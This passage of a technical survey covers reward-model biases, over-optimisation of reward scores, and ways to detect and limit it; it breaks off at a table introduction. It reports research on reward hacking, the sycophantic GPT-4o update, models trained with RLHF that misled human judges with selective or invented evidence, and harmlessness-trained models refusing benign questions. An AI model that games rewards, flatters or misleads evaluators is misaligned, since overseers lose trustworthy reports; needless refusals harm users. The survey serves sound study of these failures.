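In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten leading reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 256,000 tokens for reward models based on Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Llama 3.

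One developer built two of the ten models, one from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave high scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and also to "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012. Its lowest scores went to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, and its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code. But "homosexuals" was also among its lowest-scoring words, and "blacks" was among the Gemma-based model's. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of preference data. If so, the mechanism is the same as in the length example, but it lowers scores instead of raising them.

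The researchers then compared the reward models with people, using 1.8 million votes from a website where visitors choose which of two items ranks higher. They scored the site's roughly 7,500 items, such as "Gravity" and "Sliced bread", with each reward model. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the voters. Ignoring ties, this means two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, compared with about 65% for a reward model and the voters. Five reward models scored "Unconditional love" highest, and another scored "Sports bra" highest. The site's visitors aren't a representative sample, so their rankings are only a rough standard.

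Language models ranked the one-word answers differently from reward models. Pretrained Gemma models gave high probabilities to "The", "I" and "A", which often start sentences but are useless as one-word answers. The instruction-tuned versions were closer to the reward models, and four of the five ranked "Love" first. The least probable answers were mostly stray foreign words and bits of code, whereas the Gemma-based reward model ranked offensive words lowest. A word can be improbable because it is offensive or because it is irrelevant, and probability alone doesn't separate these cases. "Sonder" had a high reward score despite being rare.

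Most of the reward models tended to score common words higher. After the researchers controlled for whether a word was positive or negative, the effect remained significant in five of the ten models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". Reward models usually score full replies in training, so these rankings of one-token answers may not carry over to ordinary answers.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced some differences between reward models to the underlying language models. Llama-based reward models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while Gemma-based ones did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends". The word probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way before any preference training.

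To rule out differences in training data, the researchers trained two reward models at a time, one from each family, on the same preference pairs with the same settings. On about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. On another dataset, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from those based on Llama and Gemma after that many pairs.

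A reward score therefore partly reflects what a language model learned by predicting text. This is compatible with finding only weak evidence that reward models favour their own base model's style, because that test used full answers and this one used single words about values.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues propose a repair that needs no retraining. It changes the reward model's internal representation of a prompt and answer, the list of numbers from which the final layer computes the score. The researchers collect examples with a feature and examples without it, such as wordy and concise correct solutions. They average the representations of each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents the feature. Before scoring an answer with representation $h$, they remove the part of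 $h$ that lies along $p$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Suppose a reward model represents each answer with only two numbers, correctness and length, and the score is correctness plus half of length. A concise correct answer at (3, 1) scores 3.5, and an equally correct but wordy one at (3, 3) scores 4.5. The difference between them is (0, 2), which lies along the length direction. Removing that direction sets the length value to zero, so both answers score 3.

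The method works less well if the feature is correlated with quality. Suppose the examples with the feature also tended to be more correct, so that $p$ was (0.6, 0.8). Before the repair, a correct answer at (3, 1) scores 1 point higher than a wrong one at (2, 1). Afterwards the gap is only 0.4, because the repair has also removed part of the score for correctness.

In the researchers' tests, the repair worked well for hedging and, with most reward models, for length:

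| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct solution is wordy | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

DeBERTa's fall from 83.7% is a success, because that score came from rewarding length and the model could not recognise correct solutions. After the repair for hedging, the reward models still usually preferred the direct version of a correct answer when they had ranked the options correctly. When they had ranked them wrongly, they mostly preferred the hedged version. The repair for the order of options helped DeBERTa a lot and the other models only a little or not at all.

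The repair did not work well for agreement with the user. On one collection, it cut the share of wrong suggestions that Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted from 37% to 16%. But when the model's original answer was wrong, the share of correct suggestions it accepted also fell, from 57% to 17%. Agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong seem to share much of the same direction.

Fein and colleagues also classify style as resistant, but their evidence for this is weaker. They trained a simple classifier to detect each feature from the representation, removed the direction it used, and trained a second one. For style, the second classifier did little better than chance with four of the five reward models, much as it did for length and hedging. They mainly argue that style is entangled with content and varies from prompt to prompt, so no single direction could capture it.

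Correcting the reward models for length lowered their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers conclude that the loss is not significant, but their test only rules out a loss of 5 points or more, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, with almost all of the gain from DeBERTa.

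A simpler repair is to fit the trend of scores against length and subtract it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) applied a published version of this to the same five reward models. Over all answers to general requests, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and all four newer models penalised length after the repair. Best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, so it depends on the second correlation, which the repair did not reduce. Removing a direction reduced that correlation to 0.04.

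### Length as evidence of quality

One objection to all these repairs is that a longer answer may be better because it explains more or leaves out less. Stiennon and colleagues' raters preferred longer summaries to some extent. In the example with 100 pairs, the length bonus raises the reward model's accuracy in predicting choices from 60% to 70%.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests whether language models acting as judges favour longer answers for their length or their quality. One test compares an answer with a padded version, which a judge that scores only quality shouldn't prefer. The other compares a complete answer with a shortened one, so the longer answer is also the better one. Three of the five judges tended to prefer the padded version, but they also picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude slightly disfavoured padding and picked the complete answer 96% of the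 time, so a judge can favour completeness without rewarding padding. The study didn't test reward models, but the same two comparisons would work for them.

The length bonus is most misleading when an answer is long for reasons unrelated to its correctness. In the 100 pairs, length was a clue to correctness because the people or models who wrote the answers weren't trying to score well. A language model trained to raise the score can add words without adding information, so length stops being a useful clue. Fein and colleagues therefore accept scores that depend on length, as long as length doesn't make a wrong answer beat a correct one.

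Removing a partly useful feature can do harm in two ways, according to Lamparth and colleagues. The correction may be too strong, in which case a developer can weaken it, or it may remove real information about quality, which a weaker correction generally won't fix.

Features are also linked to each other, so correcting one can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. Penalising length could therefore favour flattery. When a language model was trained with such a penalty, its flattery didn't clearly increase, but its answers became more confident and less often correct.

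## What happens to the reward score when a model is trained to raise it?

Training a language model to raise a reward score usually improves its answers at first. With further training, the score often keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. The score alone can't show when this begins, because it goes up both before and after.

### The gold and proxy experiment

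Finding the turning point takes a second measure of quality that plays no part in the training. Human ratings would do, but tracing a whole curve takes a great many of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the true quality of an answer and called it the gold reward model. The experiment had four steps:

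1. The gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The answer with the higher gold score always counted as the preferred one.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. These were the proxies, and they had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a language model against one proxy at a time, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling.
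4. Along the way they recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and the KL divergence from the starting model. They shifted all the scores so that the starting model averaged 0.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold curves with two formulas, in which $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

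Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. (This β isn't the strength of the KL penalty.) Both depend on the method and on the proxy. For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on the number of samples:

$$\text{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The next table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assumes that the proxy reward equals $d$. Real proxy rewards grew roughly in proportion to $d$ at high divergences, although Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted them well.

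| Samples per prompt (N) | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sampling 60,000 answers gives about the same quality as sampling 4, but the proxy reward is four times as high.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it still fit when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has the known flaw that its slope is infinite at the start of training.

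Larger proxy reward models and more preference pairs both led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation because it started with a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy reward, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. KL divergence can also grow through changes unrelated to reward.

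Developers add a KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation, but in these runs the gold reward depended only on how far the model had diverged from its starting point, whatever the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, so it worked like early stopping. At a given divergence, it also raised the proxy reward without raising the gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that these results may depend on their training settings.

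### Why the gold reward falls

An inaccurate proxy doesn't by itself explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean on the proxy will then, on average, score 1 point above the mean on the gold reward, and one that scores 4 points above will score 2 points above. The gold reward rises half as much as the proxy but never falls. As Gao and colleagues point out, a falling gold reward means that the errors have some other pattern.

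*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out which patterns of reward model error lower answer quality under best-of-N. If errors are normally distributed and equally large for good and bad answers, more samples always help. If very large errors are common enough, they produce most of the highest scores, and the quality of the chosen answer falls back to that of a random one. If errors are larger for bad answers, even normally distributed errors can make the chosen answer worse than a random one.

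Best-of-N depends on the reward model's accuracy at the top of the score range. With 64 samples, the chosen answer is among the top-scoring 1% of the starting model's answers about half the time. A reward model could be accurate on ordinary pairs of answers and still be wrong about answers that score this high.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, including mathematics, science questions and programming. Each prompt had 32 answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on Python programming. There, picking the answer that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 gave a success rate 16.5 percentage points lower than picking one at random. For the much larger Nemotron-340B, the drop was 7.6 points.

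Over-optimisation through best-of-N therefore seems uncommon at 32 samples, although these results can't rule out a fall in accuracy at larger N. Over-optimisation was also fairly predictable. Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to find the combinations at risk and choose a limit on N, then tested the limit on the other half. On the six failing combinations, the limit gave accuracy 9.2 points higher than best-of-32. An ordinary measure of how well the reward model ranked correct answers above wrong ones identified the risky cases about as well as their own measure.

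### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation uses no separate reward model, so it has no proxy reward to track. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall anyway. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using direct preference optimisation and two related methods, each at seven KL penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

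As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. When the penalty was weak, the best model usually appeared a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, and further training made it worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. The largest hardly over-optimised when trained with IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one.

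Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the data support the hump shape more than any particular formula.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate.

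### How much improvement can preference data support?

Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one, by adding a second limit to their square-root bound on the reward gain. If the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, no training method can raise the average gold reward by more than

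$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit.

The second term comes from counting answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a model can do no better than the best of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of $n$ normally distributed values is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above their mean, and a slightly more careful version of this step gives the formula.

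Suppose $p$ is 0.01. The data then limit the gain to 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 4.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit. The KL divergence at which the two terms are equal rises from 2.6 to 8.7, and moving further from the starting model beyond that point can't help. Here $p$ stands for how far preferences on one prompt carry over to another, which nobody can measure directly, so its value is a guess.

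Their experiment updates Gao's design. The gold reward model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The preference pairs came from 1,000 Arena prompts with 300 pairs each, and the researchers varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they increased N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached. They then checked which function of $M$ best described these peaks. The following table gives the share of variation that each function explained (R²) for the smallest proxy:

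| Function of the number of comparisons | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| $\ln M$ | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| $M$ | 0.571 | 0.537 |

For the noisy labels, the researchers drew each preference at random using the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of the labels. The results clearly rule out growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They separate $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$ less well, because the two have nearly the same shape over this range. With exact labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit significantly better for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest.

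The formula gives a ceiling, so it doesn't predict how far the gold reward falls after its peak. On the four prompts the researchers examined, the gold rewards weren't quite normally distributed, with low scores more extreme than high ones. The researchers haven't yet tested the rule with human labels or with a language model trained by reinforcement learning.

### Best-of-16, worked through

Best-of-16 is a common setting, and the formulas above give a quick check on any gain reported for it. Its KL divergence is

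$$\ln 16 - \frac{15}{16} = 2.773 - 0.938 = 1.84$$

With normally distributed scores, the average gold reward can therefore rise by at most $\sqrt{2 \times 1.84}$ = 1.92 standard deviations at this KL divergence, however good the reward model is. Best-of-16 gains 1.77, the expected maximum of 16 standard normal values, if the proxy ranks answers perfectly. A model trained to the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective would gain 1.92 at the same divergence.

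A real proxy isn't perfect. If its scores and the gold rewards are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5 among the answers to a prompt, the gold reward rises by 0.88 standard deviations, half of 1.77. The proxy reward still rises by 1.77 standard deviations, because best-of-N always returns the highest-scoring answer. It would rise as much even if the reward model produced random numbers. A higher score on the reward model that chose the answers is therefore no evidence that the answers are better.

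### When perplexity gives a warning

Perplexity is good at detecting one kind of failure, in which training produces text that isn't language. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, caused such a failure by replacing the KL penalty. They wanted a model whose answers match the split in people's preferences. If 70% of people prefer one of two answers, the model should give that answer 70% of the time. The KL penalty prevents this, because the trained model inherits the starting model's leanings. They therefore maximised

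$$\sum_y q(y)\left[r(y) - \ln q(y)\right]$$

which rewards the model for spreading its probability $q$ over many answers. The optimum makes $q(y)$ proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, and the starting model no longer appears in the formula.

The starting model gives gibberish a low probability, but this safeguard is lost if training makes an answer's probability depend only on its reward score. Suppose probability is proportional to the exponential of the score, and a prompt has 100 sensible answers that score 5 each and a million meaningless strings that score −2 each. Each sensible answer is about 1,100 times as probable as each meaningless string, but there are so many strings that together they get 90% of the probability. Real vocabularies allow vastly more than a million strings, and nobody trained the reward model to score them.

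For OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, the average perplexity was 2343.56 with this method and 7.24 with the usual KL penalty. This is self-perplexity, measured on the model's own answers to 12,500 test prompts. A small share of the answers could account for the high average. OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so picking tokens completely at random gives a perplexity of about 50,000. If one answer in 20 were like that and the rest were normal, the average would be about 2,500.

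The same method gave Llama-2-7B a self-perplexity of 7.15, compared with 5.48 for the KL penalty, a difference that would not cause concern by itself. Yet one published sample from that model consists of the word "thank" repeated hundreds of times. Repetition lowers self-perplexity, and random tokens raise it.

To fix the problem, Xiao and colleagues restored the KL penalty only for answers that the starting model finds improbable. At one setting, this brought OPT's self-perplexity down to a healthy-looking 7.94. But the answers averaged 257 tokens, compared with 89 under the ordinary KL penalty, and most probably hit a length limit before the model had finished.

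### Fluent reward hacking

Reward hacking needn't make text less fluent. Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring of N answers written by the starting model. Even when N is 8,192, the KL divergence from the starting model is only 8.0 nats. For 200-token answers, that corresponds to a perplexity ratio of 1.04, so the chosen answers are hardly less predictable than usual, even if they scored highly for the wrong reasons.

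Training can lower perplexity while quality falls. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions. The reward came from GPT-4o mini, which checked each answer against a list of criteria such as "uses clear language", rather than from a reward model trained on preference pairs. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the trained model's answers to separate benchmark questions with their own criteria.

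On the medical questions, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter model rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. On the science questions, Sonnet's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. By late in training, the answers were low-entropy and template-like. Such answers tend to have low self-perplexity, so a developer who reads low perplexity as fluency would mistake this for progress.

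A judge that is always too harsh would score every version of the model lower by about the same amount, so it wouldn't produce a falling curve. The divergence between the judges is therefore better evidence of hacking than the size of the gap between their scores. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge might still make different errors as the answers change.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

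The best-known case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had seen before the launch:

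| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

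Several changes probably contributed to the sycophancy, though each had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

The account gives no reward scores or perplexities. But flattery is ordinary, predictable language, so there is no reason to expect it to have high perplexity. The episode also shows the limits of checking a reward score against people's preferences. The trial users liked the model, but a person may enjoy a flattering answer and still be worse off for it, and a preference collected straight after reading won't reflect that.

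OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

### A second reward model

The simplest check on a reward score is to score the same answers with a reward model that was not used to train the language model. Anthropic's researchers did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their preference pairs in half, trained separate reward models on each half, and trained language models to raise the scores from the first group. The two groups' scores were close early in training, but later the held-out reward models gave lower scores than the ones used in training. Training became less reliable at high scores, and larger reward models were more robust than small ones.

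A held-out reward model can detect outputs that are fluent but bad. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes language models trained mainly for harmlessness that refused to answer questions like "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but the held-out one gave them low scores.

Checking one reward model against another fails if both make the same mistake. The Anthropic researchers call their experiments inconclusive for this reason. Two halves of one dataset come from the same raters with the same instructions, so if those raters tend to choose longer answers, both reward models will probably favour them too.

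An automatic check of the result is safer where one exists. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports such a comparison for agents that operate a computer. Three reward models judged whether an agent had completed its task, and a rule-based test checked the same attempts. The figures are average changes over three applications after 75 training steps:

| Reward model used in training | Change in pass rate according to the reward model | Change according to the rules |
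|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | +30.1 points | +5.1 points |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 points | +9.5 points |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 points | +5.0 points |

Training with CUAJudge produced by far the largest apparent gain, but the agent trained with SeekJudge actually improved almost twice as much. Picking the reward model by apparent gain would therefore have led to the wrong choice. SeekJudge is the paper's own system, so independent replication would help.

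### Ensembles

Averaging several reward models removes errors that they don't share. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), the variance of the average error of $J$ reward models is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

if each has error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. Five reward models with independent errors cut the variance to a fifth. If the correlation is 0.5, five cut it only to 0.6 of its original value, and no number of them can cut it below half.

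Averaging the scores of several reward models doesn't reduce an error they all share, and looking for disagreement among the models doesn't reveal it. If five reward models all add 0.85 points for a longer answer, their scores are consistent, and the same scores would result if longer answers really were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can distinguish these two cases from the scores alone.

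In one test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing answers by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge, and the average overestimated the quality of the chosen answers less. No more complex way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. Still, the average picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32.

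Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their models already differed before fine-tuning than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but the models in both kinds still shared some failures.

### Early stopping and KL budgets

A developer who can see the gold reward can stop training at its peak. In medical runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues tested a remedy that ignores a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step so that the model can't rely on any one of them. Late in training, the best version of this remedy scored 30.1% and ordinary training scored 28.2%, but ordinary training had peaked at 31.2%. On the science questions, the late scores were 57.4% with the remedy and 50.4% with ordinary training, which had peaked at 67.5%. Stopping ordinary training at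 its peak would therefore have beaten both late scores in each domain, but it requires regular grading by a judge that costs about 20 times as much.

Without a gold reward, developers have to use indirect evidence to decide when to stop training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) does this for Llama-2-7B with a statistical detector for reward hacking. GPT-4 judged the resulting model better than one trained with a KL penalty. The paper's explanation is that the penalty restricts harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

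A KL budget takes less compute because it requires only the probabilities of the two language models. It also works to some extent for direct preference optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) changes how much weight each preference pair gets during training. With a weak KL penalty, this reweighting kept the divergence much lower and prevented the late decline in win rate, as judged by a gold reward model.

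However, no single divergence budget suits every run. Aouad's formula implies that the right budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and Gao's results imply that it differs between best-of-N and reinforcement learning. A small budget also allows targeted changes that matter a great deal. If a starting model tells one user in 100 to skip a prescribed medicine and training raises that to one in 10, the divergence is only 0.14.

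The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues more generally that weaker optimisation doesn't fix an unreliable reward. In the programming tasks that Gui and colleagues tested, three reward models made results worse from the second sample onwards, so it was best not to optimise against them at all.

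## What does one average score hide, and what should be reported with it?

Two language models can have the same average reward score even if one is slightly better than its starting model on every prompt and the other is much worse on a few. The average also doesn't show whether a model keeps giving the same answer, which aspects of quality improved, or whether another reward model would give similar results.

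### Equal gains

Suppose developers train three models from one starting model. A single reward model scores all four on the same 100 prompts, of which 80 are easy and 20 are hard. These (invented) figures are average changes from the starting model's scores:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 prompts | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Easy prompts | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Hard prompts | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
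| Worst ten prompts | +0.5 | −1.5 | −4.0 |
| Predicted win rate over the starting model | 62% | 62% | 66% |

Three models each gained an average of 0.5 in reward model score on the same 100 prompts, 80 easy and 20 hard. Model A gained 0.5 on every prompt. Model B gained 1 on each easy prompt and lost 1.5 on each hard one. Model C gained 1 on 90 prompts and lost 4 on the other ten, eight of them easy and two hard. Splitting the prompts by difficulty reveals B's losses but not C's, because C's average gain is 0.5 in both groups. C's losses appear only when its ten worst prompts are reported separately.

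The last row applies the Bradley–Terry model to each prompt. Model C has the highest predicted win rate because a terrible answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one.

A score can also stay the same while accuracy falls. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 point for a warm tone:

| | Correct answers | Warm answers | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
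| Starting model | 80% | 20% | 1.8 |
| Aligned model | 70% | 40% | 1.8 |

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found a similar trade-off in real models. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on chatbot replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They tested the models with questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', and the gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. When they fine-tuned three of the models on replies in a cold style instead, the change in error rate ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' additional errors.

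The problem mostly didn't show up on standard benchmarks. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except Llama-8B, which scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU. The researchers didn't use a reward model, so their results show that warmth and accuracy can move in opposite directions, but they don't show that raising a reward score causes this.

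Human approval can also rise when accuracy does not. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had 3 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and 10 minutes to judge each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Share of human judgements that were wrong |
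|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. The models were small and are now old, but the study shows why a human win rate can't replace checking the answers.

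### Fifty answers to one prompt

A model that gives fifty different good answers to a prompt can have the same average score as one that gives the same good answer fifty times. Jiang and colleagues measured this kind of repetition in an experiment separate from their study of human ratings. They had 25 language models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. Another model converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that answers with similar meanings have a similarity close to 1. For each model and request, the researchers averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers.

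The average was above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and request, even though a temperature of 1 and nucleus sampling at 0.9 allow a good deal of variety. With a method designed to increase variety, which removes very unlikely tokens so that the temperature can be set to 2, 61% of answer pairs were still above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

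A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret by itself. Random pairs of answers had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but they usually answered different requests, so their topics differed. Jiang and colleagues offer the 0.1 to 0.2 range only as a guide to the scale. A better baseline would be many people's answers to the same request, or the starting model's answers. The experiment also compared finished models, so it doesn't show how much of the repetition came from preference training.

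Best-of-N sampling helps less when a model gives near-identical answers to a prompt, because those answers tend to have similar reward scores and the expected gain is proportional to the spread of the scores.

### Several qualities in one number

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, introduced MRMBench, a benchmark that tests reward models on six qualities separately. The researchers leave the reward model unchanged and take its internal representation of a prompt and answer. For each quality, they train a small classifier to predict a human label, such as harmful or harmless, from this representation. These are the accuracies of four reward models on the easier version, which has two labels for each quality:

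| Reward model | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 69.9% | 91.1% | 82.2% | 79.6% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 82.2% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 72.7% | 90.9% | 82.2% | 78.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 70.9% | 74.5% | 72.6% | 90.9% | 81.2% | 76.2% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5% | 71.7% | 74.5% | 72.5% | 90.9% | 82.2% | 74.4% |

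The model with the best average score is the worst of the four on coherence. Huo and colleagues found no reward model that ranked high on all six qualities.

The differences on harmlessness are large, but some of the other columns probably contain little information. Five of the eleven reward models in the main results scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as they would if their classifiers gave every answer the more common label. On the harder version, which has three labels, RM-Gemma-2B scored 27.2% on correctness and 21.5% on coherence, both below the 33% expected from random guessing.

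MRMBench also measures what a reward model represents, which may differ from what affects its score. A reward model could represent harmfulness accurately but give it no weight in the final layer. Developers can test whether a feature affects the score by changing only that feature of an answer and scoring it again, as Fein and colleagues did with hedging.

Huo and colleagues checked whether the benchmark predicts training results. They trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs and used each one to train a copy of the same language model. For every quality, the reward model's accuracy and the language model's win rate correlated above 0.8. But a reward model trained on more data tends to be more accurate on every quality, so this doesn't show that accuracy on one quality predicts improvement in that quality specifically.

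### Reward models and raters that disagree

A different reward model can rank the same answers quite differently. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), a Qwen3 model wrote ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and three public reward models ranked them:

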